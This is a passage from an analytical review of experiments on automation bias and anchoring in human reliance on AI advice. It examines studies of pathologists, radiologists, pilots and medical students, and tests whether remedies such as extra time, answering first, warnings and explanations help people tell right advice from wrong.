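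The inertial rule closely resembles insufficient adjustment from a person's own answer. The person moves towards the nearest acceptable value and stops before reaching it. Kovach and colleagues caution that they fitted the rules to describe the answers, not to identify the mental process behind them. Some of the updating may also be sensible, because people who know that their confident answers are often wrong have good reason to reconsider when an AI contradicts them.

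The individual results are less consistent than the averages. Nearly everyone tended to move towards the AI's advice, and to move further when it contradicted them more strongly. But only 47% met the researchers' criteria for having a point beyond which confirming advice no longer moved them. An inertial rule with personal thresholds predicted individuals' answers better than the standard inertial rule or the flexible version of Bayes' rule. It did about as well as a rule in which people move a fixed share of the way towards a typical belief for each announcement.

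Occasional copying could also produce larger average movements after a contradiction. Suppose a person usually ignores "More likely Over 21" but on one round in ten adopts a belief of 80%. The average movement is then 7.5 points from a first belief of 5%, 4 points from 40% and only half a point from 75%. A researcher who fitted a model to that person's average would infer cautious compromise, although the person never compromised. To distinguish copying from compromise, researchers need to look at all the second answers that followed a given first answer. After a first answer of 5%, copying would leave most second answers at 5% and a few at 80%, whereas compromise would put most of them a little above 5%.

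## Experiments that try to weaken the pull of AI advice

The three explanations suggest different ways to weaken the pull of AI advice. Experimenters can give people more time if the cause is insufficient adjustment, ask them to look for evidence on both sides if it is selective accessibility, or have them answer before seeing the advice if it is attribute substitution. A remedy's success is some evidence for the matching explanation, but it is often weak, because one remedy can work in several ways. A remedy may also reduce reliance on bad advice only by reducing reliance on all advice.

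### Lower reliance and better discrimination

Suppose a pathologist and an AI disagree on 100 samples about whether each has enough tumour cells for a genetic test. The AI is right on 60 and the pathologist on 40.

| | Switches to the AI when it is right | Switches to the AI when it is wrong | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 45 of 60 | 30 of 40 | 55 |
| Remedy that only lowers reliance | 30 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 50 |
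| Remedy that improves discrimination | 45 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 65 |

Both remedies prevent 10 harmful switches, but the first also prevents 15 helpful ones and leaves her less accurate than before. If an experiment measured only responses to wrong advice, the two remedies would appear equally successful.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes two measures, from Schemmer and colleagues, that can show whether a remedy only lowers reliance on AI advice or helps people tell right advice from wrong. The first is how often people switch to right advice after a wrong first answer, and the second is how often they keep a right first answer when the advice is wrong. If a remedy only lowers reliance, the first measure falls (for example, from 75% to 50%) as the second rises (from 25% to 50%). If it helps people tell right advice from wrong, the second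 can rise without a fall in the first.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes a similar distinction between the loss from following an AI too often or too rarely and the loss from failing to tell good advice from bad. Without a remedy, the pathologist could gain 5 right answers by always following the AI, but she can't gain the other 40 until she can tell which advice is wrong.

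### More time

In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) asked 47 people online to predict whether students would pass a course, given ten facts about each student, such as absences and past failures. Participants first practised on 15 students and learned the right answer each time. The researchers told them that an AI model was 85% accurate and chose practice cases that matched that figure, but the model was 66.5% accurate on new cases.

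In the 36 test cases, people saw the AI's prediction together with the facts and had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds to decide. In eight of these cases, the researchers reversed a correct prediction, which lowered the advice's accuracy to 58.3%. People rejected 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. In the other 28 cases, they disagreed with the AI only about 10% of the time, however long they had.

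With extra time, people caught more of the planted errors without rejecting more of the other advice, which suggests that time helped them tell the two apart. The estimate is imprecise, though, because each person saw only two planted errors at each time limit. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of 15 extra seconds runs from about 1.5 to 27 percentage points.

Extra time also doesn't seem to have helped people catch the AI's own mistakes. The published accuracy implies that the AI was wrong on about seven of the 28 unreversed cases. The chart shows people disagreeing with the AI on 10% of the 28, so even if every disagreement fell on one of those seven, people accepted at least 60% of the AI's mistakes. Collins suspects an error in the chart, because 10% is implausibly low.

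The result is also weak evidence for insufficient adjustment, because there are no values between "pass" and "fail" to adjust through, and people with more time could read more of the ten facts. Collins points out that disagreement looks the same whether people adjust from the AI's answer or defer to it unless they see a clear reason not to. Deadlines had no clear effect on anchoring in the experiments with arbitrary numbers, where people could have adjusted in steps.

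Rastogi and colleagues then ran a larger experiment with 479 people and 40 cases. This time the AI lacked three of the ten facts, so people could have information that it didn't. The researchers divided the cases equally between high-confidence and low-confidence AI predictions.

| Group | Right when the AI was wrong with low confidence | Right overall |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, 25 seconds | 61.8% | 61.9% |
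| AI, 18 seconds | 36.4% | 61.5% |
| AI, 10 or 25 seconds at random | 36.2% | 61.1% |
| AI, 25 seconds if its confidence was low and 10 if high | 37.5% | 61.0% |
| The same, with "low" or "high" confidence shown | 43.8% | 61.9% |

People given 25 seconds were right 37.5% of the time, barely more than the 36.4% for people given 18 seconds. The account also predicts that people given only 10 seconds will agree with the AI more, but on the high-confidence cases they agreed less than people given 18 seconds (84% compared with 88.1%). The researchers suspect that the 10-second group came to distrust the AI after getting more time only on cases where the AI did badly.

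Showing the AI's confidence helped more, which rational weighting easily explains. The published accuracy figures imply that the AI was right about 70% of the time when its confidence was high and only about half the time when it was low. Someone who knows which predictions are close to chance should give them less weight.

### Whether following the advice was a bias

People without the AI got 61.8% of the low-confidence errors right, compared with about 37% in most of the groups that saw its predictions. Rastogi and colleagues attribute differences like this to anchoring bias. Collins objects that following advice described as 85% accurate isn't a bias. Suppose someone is right 62% of the time alone, believes the 85% figure and thinks the AI's errors are independent of their own. When the two disagree, they should expect the AI to be right with probability

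$$\frac{0.85 \cdot 0.38}{0.85 \cdot 0.38 + 0.15 \cdot 0.62} \approx 0.78.$$

The paper supports this part of the objection. The researchers deliberately overstated the AI's accuracy to induce anchoring, and they describe giving feedback only during practice, so people had little chance to discover the overstatement. Any use of the advice would also have made people less accurate on the cases where it was wrong, so they could have matched the group without AI on those cases only by ignoring it completely. This doesn't rule out anchoring. A group that knew the AI's true accuracy would be a better test, because if its members followed the advice just as often, the false 85% accuracy figure couldn't explain why.

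Collins also argues that every condition that reduced agreement with wrong advice reduced agreement with right advice too. Rastogi and colleagues report instead that the groups with AI did about equally well except where the AI was wrong with low confidence. Those cases made up about a quarter of the total, so raising accuracy on them from 36.4% to 43.8% should have raised overall accuracy by about 1.9 points. It rose by only 0.4, from 61.5% to 61.9%. The group that saw the AI's confidence must therefore have done worse on the other cases, offsetting most of its gain. The AI was right on most of those other cases, so the averages mostly support Collins.

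The overall accuracies are what one would expect if people couldn't tell good advice from bad at all. People working alone agreed with the AI on 62.3% of cases and were about as accurate as it was, so both were right on about 42% of cases, only the person on 20% and only the AI on 18%. Someone who followed the AI on any random share of the disagreements would therefore be right 60% to 62% of the time. All four groups with AI were in that range. Someone who always picked the right answer when they and the AI disagreed would have reached 80%.

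Collins thinks people rely on AI too little more often than too much. He cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people working with AI usually did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. He also reanalysed data from Dietvorst and colleagues and found that people who could change ten of a statistical model's forecasts made them less accurate on average. More time to move away from the advice could have made those forecasts even worse. But a team can also do worse than its AI because the person chooses badly which recommendations to override, so these results don't show that people should simply defer more.

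### Answering before seeing the advice

If people adjust too little from their own first answer, answering first should make them follow bad advice less, but good advice less too.

Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, ran an experiment with 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university. For each of 12 classroom scenarios, they chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it. An answer counted as right only if both choices matched those of an expert panel. One group answered, saw an AI recommendation and answered again. A second group saw the recommendation before answering and could then revise their answer. A third group had no AI.

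Half of the recommendations were sound and half were misleading. One scenario described a pupil who rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading recommendation was to call on pupils at random, because the pupil's silence supposedly showed low engagement.

| | Answered first | Saw the advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Right after sound advice | 65.2% | 66.2% |
| Right after misleading advice | 53.5% | 37.3% |
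| Copied both parts of the misleading advice | 25.8% | 46.8% |

This looks like better discrimination between sound and misleading advice. Yan's comparisons with the third group imply that trainees without AI were right roughly half the time. Compared with that, those who saw the advice first gained about 15 points from sound advice and lost about 13 from misleading advice. Those who answered first gained almost as much and seem to have lost nothing. If they had simply relied on the AI less, their gain should have shrunk along with their loss.

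The evidence on sound advice is less certain than the table suggests. After adjusting for the trainees' earlier scores, the estimate was unfavorable to answering first, and its confidence interval includes a loss of roughly 10 points. This matters because real systems may be wrong much less than half the time. If 90% of the advice were sound, the advantage of answering first would shrink from about 8 points to less than 1, and a true loss of 2 points on sound advice would cancel it.

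Some of the trainees who answered first must also have changed their answers in ways the AI's advice didn't support. After sound advice, 19.5% of all answers changed from wrong to right, and after misleading advice, 10.3% changed from right to wrong. If those had been the only changes, 45.7% of the initial answers would have been right on items with sound advice and 63.8% on items with misleading advice. But each scenario came with sound advice for about half of the trainees and misleading advice for the rest, so the two initial scores should have been about equal. Perhaps a misleading recommendation led some trainees to reread the scenario and notice a mistake of their own.

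All three accounts can explain why trainees copied the AI less after answering first. Adjustment from a first answer also predicts that they would use sound advice less, but the results did not clearly show this. Yan did not measure what the trainees attended to and does not claim to have identified a mechanism. The procedures also differed in more than order, because only the trainees who answered first had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's.

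*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* shows how easily such comparisons can mislead. People agreed with correct advice more often when they saw it alongside the faces than when they saw it after a first answer. But the comparison left out trials where the first answer already matched the AI's, because no advice appeared on them. Including those matching answers reversed the result, with higher agreement among people who answered first. There were too few cases of wrong advice to say much about discrimination.

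*Anchor-In-The-Loop* (Suffel, 2026) describes the design of a laboratory experiment that varies both the order of advice and the warnings about its accuracy, using a forecasting task inspired by aviation. The paper reports no results yet.

### Warning people about errors

Warning people about anchoring has mostly failed to reduce the pull of arbitrary numbers, but a warning about a particular AI can also help people judge how much weight its advice deserves.

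In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) used a simplified version of the pathologist's task. People classified fictional tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI gave advice on 60 samples and was wrong on ten of them, all with the same 60–40 mix of colours. People then classified 25 more samples without advice.

The table shows how often people misclassified samples with that mix, first with the AI's wrong advice and later without it. It also shows their errors on samples with the reverse mix, where the AI was right.

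| Experiment and message | AI wrong | AI right | AI switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| 1: no accuracy given | 29% | 5% | 19% |
| 2: general warning | 17% | 6% | 14% |
| 2: no warning | 30% | 6% | 28% |
| 3: general warning | 32% | 5% | 15% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 3% | 24% |

In the first two experiments, people who had read about errors accepted less wrong advice than the others and made about as many mistakes when the AI was right. They were better at telling right advice from wrong, but they hardly needed the AI for this task. In the third experiment, a group that never received the AI's advice made errors on only 4% of the samples for which the other groups received wrong advice. The experiments therefore can't show how much a warning harms people who do need the advice.

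The third experiment repeated the second with new participants, and this time the warning had no significant effect while the AI was giving advice. Vicente and Matute recommend stressing an AI's errors over its accuracy, but the evidence for that is also weak. The difference between "20% wrong" and "80% correct", which carry the same information, was not significant.

People who followed the AI more don't seem to have overestimated its accuracy. At the end of the first experiment, those who had received no accuracy figure guessed that the AI was wrong 22% of the time. It was actually wrong 17% of the time, and the guesses of both other groups were further off. But those who had received no figure may have learned how often the AI was wrong only after following much of its wrong advice.

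Some of the AI's influence also lasted after the advice had disappeared. In the third experiment, people who had used the AI without a warning made errors on 24% of the affected samples after it was turned off, compared with 6% among those who had never used it. They no longer had a label on the screen to copy or adjust from, so they had probably learned to classify those samples the way the AI did. Answering before seeing the advice would not prevent this if what they had learned also shaped their first answers.

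### Explaining the advice

Under selective accessibility, an explanation that lists the AI's reasons could strengthen the pull of its advice by showing people more evidence for the AI's answer. If people instead copy advice because checking it takes too much work, an explanation should help only when it makes checking easier.

Three of the five experiments by Cecil and colleagues tested explanations of the AI's advice, with 791 students judging résumés. In two of them, a heatmap coloured the words that most influenced the advice. In the third, bars showed how fully the applicant met each criterion, so students could notice when the advice didn't follow from the bars. Neither kind of explanation reliably changed how often students were right, whether the advice was correct or not, but the bars made students more confident after wrong advice.

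These experiments also give no sign that extra time alone protects people from bad advice. Students had 45 seconds per résumé in the first of the five, 60 seconds in the first heatmap experiment and no limit in the second. Those given wrong advice were 10.6, 9.5 and 10.6 points less accurate, respectively, than students without advice. Comparing separate experiments is less reliable than randomising the time limit within one.

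A heatmap on a résumé may not save much work, because someone still has to compare the résumé with the criteria. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about manipulation in conversations with AI, summarises five earlier studies with 731 people. In those studies, explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice only when checking the advice took less effort than solving the problem alone. This fits the idea that the advice replaces checking, whether or not people notice.

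Explanations can even increase reliance. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026), 200 people decided whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000. They answered, saw an AI's verdict and could then change their answer. About half also saw which features of the car had influenced the verdict. The researchers had altered some of the AI's input data so that it was right only 50% of the time. On average, people made 1.0 harmful switches and 0.6 helpful ones.

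People who found the AI more transparent switched more often to both wrong advice and right advice, with almost identical standardised effects of 0.173 and 0.174. This looks like more reliance without better discrimination. For wrong advice, Matschak and colleagues split the effect into three parts:

$$\underbrace{-0.255}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{0.211}_{\text{through trust}} + \underbrace{0.217}_{\text{through responsibility}} = 0.173$$

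On their interpretation, understanding the AI's reasoning directly helped people resist its mistakes. But it also made them think the AI was more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and these two effects together outweighed the direct benefit.

That interpretation depends on survey answers people gave after the task. Someone who had just followed the AI several times might call it competent and easy to understand to make sense of having followed it. The researchers randomised only whether people saw explanations, which correlated only weakly with harmful switches (0.105) and hardly at all with helpful ones (0.039). With 200 people, neither correlation is clearly different from zero. The experiment is therefore better evidence that trust and reliance are correlated than that explanations cause either.

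Even if trust explains the switching, people may have knowingly deferred to the AI, which wouldn't be attribute substitution. Matschak and colleagues did not track what people looked at or how they reached their answers, so selective accessibility also remains possible.

### Making people stop and think

Another approach, cognitive forcing, interrupts people before they can simply accept the advice, for example by asking for their own answer first or by making them wait or reflect. According to *AI Watchdog*, such measures have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have when people make a single decision at a time.

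*College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* compared students who used ChatGPT freely with students who also had to reflect. Those who used it freely accepted 62.4% of its wrong recommendations, while those who reflected accepted 39.7%. The paper concludes that reflection helped selectively, since both groups often followed correct advice.

Reflection probably also made students less willing to follow good advice. It reduced how often they revised their answers towards ChatGPT's from 58.6% of trials to 46.8%, a fall of about 12 points. The fall for wrong advice was about 23 points. If the two measures are comparable, ChatGPT would have to be wrong in about half of all trials for wrong advice to account for the whole fall in revisions. If it was right more often than that, students must have become less willing to follow good advice too.

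*AI Watchdog* cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing measures failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, and they did especially little for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. That makes sense if people follow advice to save effort, because someone can sit through a pause without using it to think.

When a pause does reduce reliance on AI advice, it is also hard to tell which mechanism it affected. A pathologist who has to wait before accepting an estimate of 60% might adjust it further, check the sparse regions or realise that she hadn't really judged the slide. Considering the opposite, the remedy that worked on the car experts, is more specific because people have to look for evidence against the number. To learn how a prompt works with AI advice, researchers would need to record where the pathologist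 looks during the pause and whether her estimate moves in small steps or jumps to a new value. They would also need slides on which 60% is correct, to check that the prompt doesn't lead her away from good advice.

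## Professionals using decision aids

Most participants in the experiments on AI advice were students or people recruited online, and many knew little about their tasks. Someone who is right only half the time has little reason to reject an AI's advice and little idea how to check it. Professionals working on realistic cases have a first answer worth defending and know where to look for evidence against the advice. They are also hard to recruit, so studies of them are small.

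### Halfway to the AI's estimate

Rosbach and colleagues recruited 25 pathologists, two residents and one other member of pathology staff. More than half of the 28 had over 15 years of experience. Each estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images of breast or bowel cancer, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each session, a countdown limited them to 10 seconds per image for half of the images.

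The researchers used a working AI model instead of planting errors. They had trained it on only one of the study's three image collections. It was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest, some too high and some too low. Along with the model's number, the screen showed the experts the cells it had detected and some example images meant to explain its reasoning.

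On the score that uses absolute distances, the experts gave the AI an average weight of 0.51. The AI seems to have helped them, as their average error fell from 13.6 points to 11.7 without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But everyone had the AI in the second session, so practice may explain part of the gain. A weight of 0.51 is about right when the AI and its user are equally accurate and make independent errors. However, some experts consistently beat the AI and others did worse, so the right weight differed from person to person, and we can't tell from the average whether each expert came near theirs.

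The regression, which keeps the direction of movement, gave a similar result for all 560 pairs of estimates:

$$\text{final estimate} = \text{constant} + 0.55 \cdot \text{own first estimate} + 0.44 \cdot \text{AI's estimate}$$

The model also accounts for people who generally answer high or low. If an expert's first estimates for two images were the same, but the AI's estimate was 10 points higher for one, her final estimate for that image would be 4.4 points higher on average.

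Rosbach and colleagues treat the 0.44 as evidence of anchoring. But no group read the images twice without AI, and rereading alone can produce a coefficient like this. Suppose the true share varies between images with a standard deviation of 25 points. Suppose also that every reading, and the AI's estimate, misses the truth by an independent error with a standard deviation of 15 points, and that the experts ignore the AI completely. The final estimate is then just a second noisy reading of the image. The first reading and the AI's estimate are equally good clues to it, so the regression gives each of them a coefficient of

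$$\frac{1/15^2}{1/15^2 + 1/15^2 + 1/25^2} \approx 0.42.$$

This is an extreme case. An expert who overestimates a crowded image once will probably do so again, which would raise the coefficient on her own reading and lower the one on the AI's. The improvement in accuracy also suggests that the AI had some real influence. Still, 0.44 probably overstates that influence, and without a comparison group we can't say by how much.

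The same problem affects a comparison that seems to show good judgment. The coefficients were 0.74 for the AI and 0.26 for the expert when the AI was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and 0.30 and 0.64 when it was further away. The experts may have been able to tell good advice from bad, but taking a second look could also contribute to this difference. The AI was most likely to be closer when the expert's first reading was badly wrong. In those cases, a second look at the same image would tend to bring the expert nearer the truth, and so nearer the AI's estimate, even without the AI's advice.

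### Ten seconds per image

The coefficient for the expert's own reading was 0.57 without the countdown and 0.50 with it, while the coefficient for the AI's reading was 0.41 without it and 0.48 with it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure strengthened the anchoring, but they fitted a separate model to each half of the data and did not test whether the coefficients differed between the two.

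The average weight rose from 0.48 to 0.54 when experts were hurried (p = 0.017). This is reasonable evidence that hurried experts moved relatively further from their first estimates. It is weaker evidence that they moved towards the AI, because the score ignores direction and also rises if hurried readings are more erratic.

If the weight on the AI did rise, that fits insufficient adjustment and substitution, though not selective accessibility in particular. Rational weighting also predicts a rise, and one of about the right size. The countdown increased the experts' unaided errors by a factor of about 1.13. If the AI's errors were as large as the experts' unhurried ones, the ideal weight on the AI would go from 0.5 to

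$$\frac{1.13^2}{1.13^2 + 1} \approx 0.56,$$

a rise of 0.06, the same as in the measured weights. I would not read much into so close a match, because the AI's errors may have been larger or smaller than this and the increase in the experts' errors was barely significant. But it does mean that the countdown result is no evidence of a bias.

Experts also overturned correct judgments after wrong advice, which is a different finding from moving partway towards the AI. This happened in 38 cases, about 7% of the aided estimates, with 19 under the countdown and 19 without it. In these cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as a sign that time pressure made the automation bias more severe, but with 19 cases on each side and errors this varied, a gap of 8 points could easily be chance.

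More experienced people relied on the AI less. The weight they gave its advice fell by about 0.06 for each step up a four-step scale of experience, from under 5 years to over 15. All of the accounts are consistent with this if experienced people are more certain of their answers. Only two participants had under 5 years of experience, so the slope depends mainly on differences among those with at least 5 years.

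*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience also helped, but did not fully protect radiologists from wrong suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The suggestions were all correct for the first 10 images, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These drops look more like adopting the advice than moving halfway to it, although they combine the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones.

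### Signs that people stop checking

*Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* argues for recording gaze because final answers don't show whether a person went back to the evidence. Under anchoring-and-adjustment, a person can search the evidence fully and still adjust too little. Selective accessibility predicts a search that favours evidence for the advice, while attribute substitution doesn't require a search.

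A sensible person with 60 slides to get through will spend less time on each if the AI is usually right, so looking less is not in itself a bias.

Research on this question began in cockpit simulators. In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) worried that checklists that tracked skipped items might create new problems while solving others. In a simulated engine fire, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, 75% of the pilots did so despite contrary indicators, compared with 25% of those who used a traditional checklist. The difference shows that the automated checklist affected pilots' decisions, but not whether they overlooked the indicators or saw them and trusted the checklist more.

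The 1998 simulation by Mosier, Skitka and Heers came closer to measuring whether pilots checked the automation. Trying to make some pilots feel accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other cues, and they made fewer errors. Conscientious pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable, check the automation and avoid errors. Some pilots also reported remembering cues that would have supported their decision but had not been there. That fits selective accessibility if the advice brought matching evidence to mind, though pilots may also have filled in the gaps when they explained their decisions afterwards.

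Researchers can log people's information requests instead of relying on their memory of what they checked. In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree prescribed drugs for fictional patients. Each patient's list of drugs included one that was dangerous for that patient. Students could open a drug reference at any time, and the researchers told them to trust it over the computer's alerts. In some scenarios the alerts were correct. In others the computer gave no alert for the dangerous drug and a false alert for a safe one, and in the rest there were no alerts.

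Students who opened any references spent 34% of the task time reading them without alerts, 27% with wrong alerts and 18% with correct ones. The figure for correct alerts may be low because a student who knows which drug to worry about has less to look up. But when wrong alerts failed to flag the dangerous drug, fewer students opened the reference for it than when there were no alerts at all, and those who didn't open it were more likely to prescribe the drug. They seem to have taken the lack of an alert to mean the drug was safe, which fits attribute substitution better than the other explanations.

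But many students checked and still got it wrong. Even after opening the reference that contradicted a false warning, 45.9% obeyed the warning. After opening the reference for the dangerous drug, 46% still prescribed it when the alerts were wrong, and so did 35% when there were no alerts. The 35% suggests that many of these errors came from misreading the reference or not knowing what to look for, and would have happened without the alerts. The alerts may account for the other 11 points. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an earlier paper on the same experiment, links errors like these to "looking-but-not-seeing". Taking in the reference and obeying the alert anyway would be strong automation bias, but a log of opened pages can't distinguish that from skimming the page.

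### Where experts look

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the gaze of 10 breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with an AI that marked suspicious areas. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the median reader's detection rate fell from 71% to 39%.

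The gaze data offer only slight support for the idea that readers stopped looking where the AI had marked nothing. On those 14 cases, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with the AI and 0.47 without it, about one fewer in half a minute. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers' view that this reflects "reduced search effort". The change seems small compared with the large drop in detection, and a fixation rate doesn't show whether anyone looked at the cancer. The readers clearly hadn't given up searching, so the simplest version of substitution is wrong here. They may have searched in the wrong places, or looked at the tumour and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it.

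The median reader correctly cleared 21% of 14 normal mammograms without the AI and 39% with it, even though the AI had wrongly marked all of them. Following the marks should have caused more false alarms. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one of these mammograms, on which the AI scored its marks 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers flagged something on it when working alone, but only two did with the AI. The readers may have taken a score of 35 to mean "probably nothing", in which case they were still following the AI.

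Alternatively, the readers may have become less willing to call women back in the second session for some other reason. That would also have lowered their detection rate, so the missing AI marks might not account for the whole 32-point drop. The detection rate for cancers that the AI did mark would help to settle this, since a general reluctance should have lowered that too. Hall reports that gaze changed only when the AI was wrong. This is odd if the lack of a mark makes people relax, because readers couldn't tell when a mark was wrongly missing. But the set contained just six normal cases that the AI correctly left unmarked, too few to rule out a similar change in gaze on those cases.

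In another mammography study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues found a clearer shift in where radiologists looked when they had AI support. HealthDay's *AI Support Improves Breast Cancer Detection Accuracy in Mammography* reports that the 12 radiologists read images from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. With the AI, their gaze covered 9.5% of the breast area instead of 11.1%, and they spent more time looking at the lesions. The probability that they would rate a woman with cancer as more suspicious than a woman without it also rose from 0.93 to 0.97.

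Selective accessibility would predict this pattern, but memory isn't needed to explain it, because marks on an image draw attention to particular places. Looking more at the marked areas wasn't a mistake, since most of the marks were in the right places. According to a comment by Wolfe in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, the AI alone did better than the radiologists did with its help, so they may have relied on it too little.

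Decision aids don't always narrow a radiologist's search. In a pilot study of chest X-rays, *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, radiologists who saw boxes around suspected lesions found the lesions sooner and looked at them longer, but they also took more time overall and covered more of the lungs. Perhaps the boxes saved them effort that they then used to search the rest of the image.

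None of these studies separates an expert's search before she forms an opinion from her search after she sees the advice. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) comes closer. Nineteen intensive-care doctors examined a mannequin with simulated sepsis, chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change the doses. The researchers had made some of the recommendations unsafe.

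Doctors fixated on the AI's screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. So they noticed that something was off, which both insufficient adjustment and attribute substitution allow when a number looks wrong. Almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation rather than the four explanations beside it, though the study was too small to rule out a difference in fixations on the explanations. Looking more at the recommendation does not mean that the doctors checked it against the patient. The number of fixations had no strong relationship with the weight of advice, so doctors who looked more did not reliably follow the AI less.

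What people look at may matter more than how long they look. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment with deliberately wrong advice in which heatmaps showed which parts of the image had influenced the AI. Among junior radiologists, the heatmaps cut the share of biased decisions from 41.7% to 20.0%. Heatmaps did not help students judging résumés, but a radiologist can quickly see that the AI has used the wrong patch of tissue. In the most experienced group, about one in six of the wrong recommendations still led to a biased decision.

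### Workload and simulated stakes

Some of these errors may come from having too much to do, in which case they may not count as automation bias, according to Jovchevski and colleagues. The 10-second countdown in the pathology study is a borderline case. It is also artificial, since pathologists normally hurry because they have many slides to review, not because each slide has a time limit.

The prescribing experiment gives some evidence against overload as the main cause. Students with eight drugs to prescribe spent a smaller share of their time on references than students with three (19.5% compared with 33.6%), but were about as likely to open the relevant one. Those who missed a dangerous drug also experienced less mental load than those who caught it. But skipping the checks leaves less to think about, so the low load may be a result of the shortcut rather than a sign that they had effort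 to spare.

None of these experiments put a real patient or aircraft at risk. People may take more care when one is at risk, or less care at the end of a long shift. In a press release from RSNA, a radiology society, Gommers says that radiologists need to feel accountable for their own decisions, but the cockpit study suggests that this feeling is hard for others to instill.

The AI systems were also wrong unusually often. Taib and colleagues chose their cases so that the AI was right on only 32 of 60. Readers who expected its usual accuracy would have trusted it too much even if their reasoning was sound. Fewer errors in practice would mean less harm overall, but *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* notes that people are worse at catching the mistakes of highly accurate systems. In an editorial that Hall quotes, the radiologist Paola Clauser writes that even experienced readers who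 are used to an AI performing well might not notice when a software update makes it worse.
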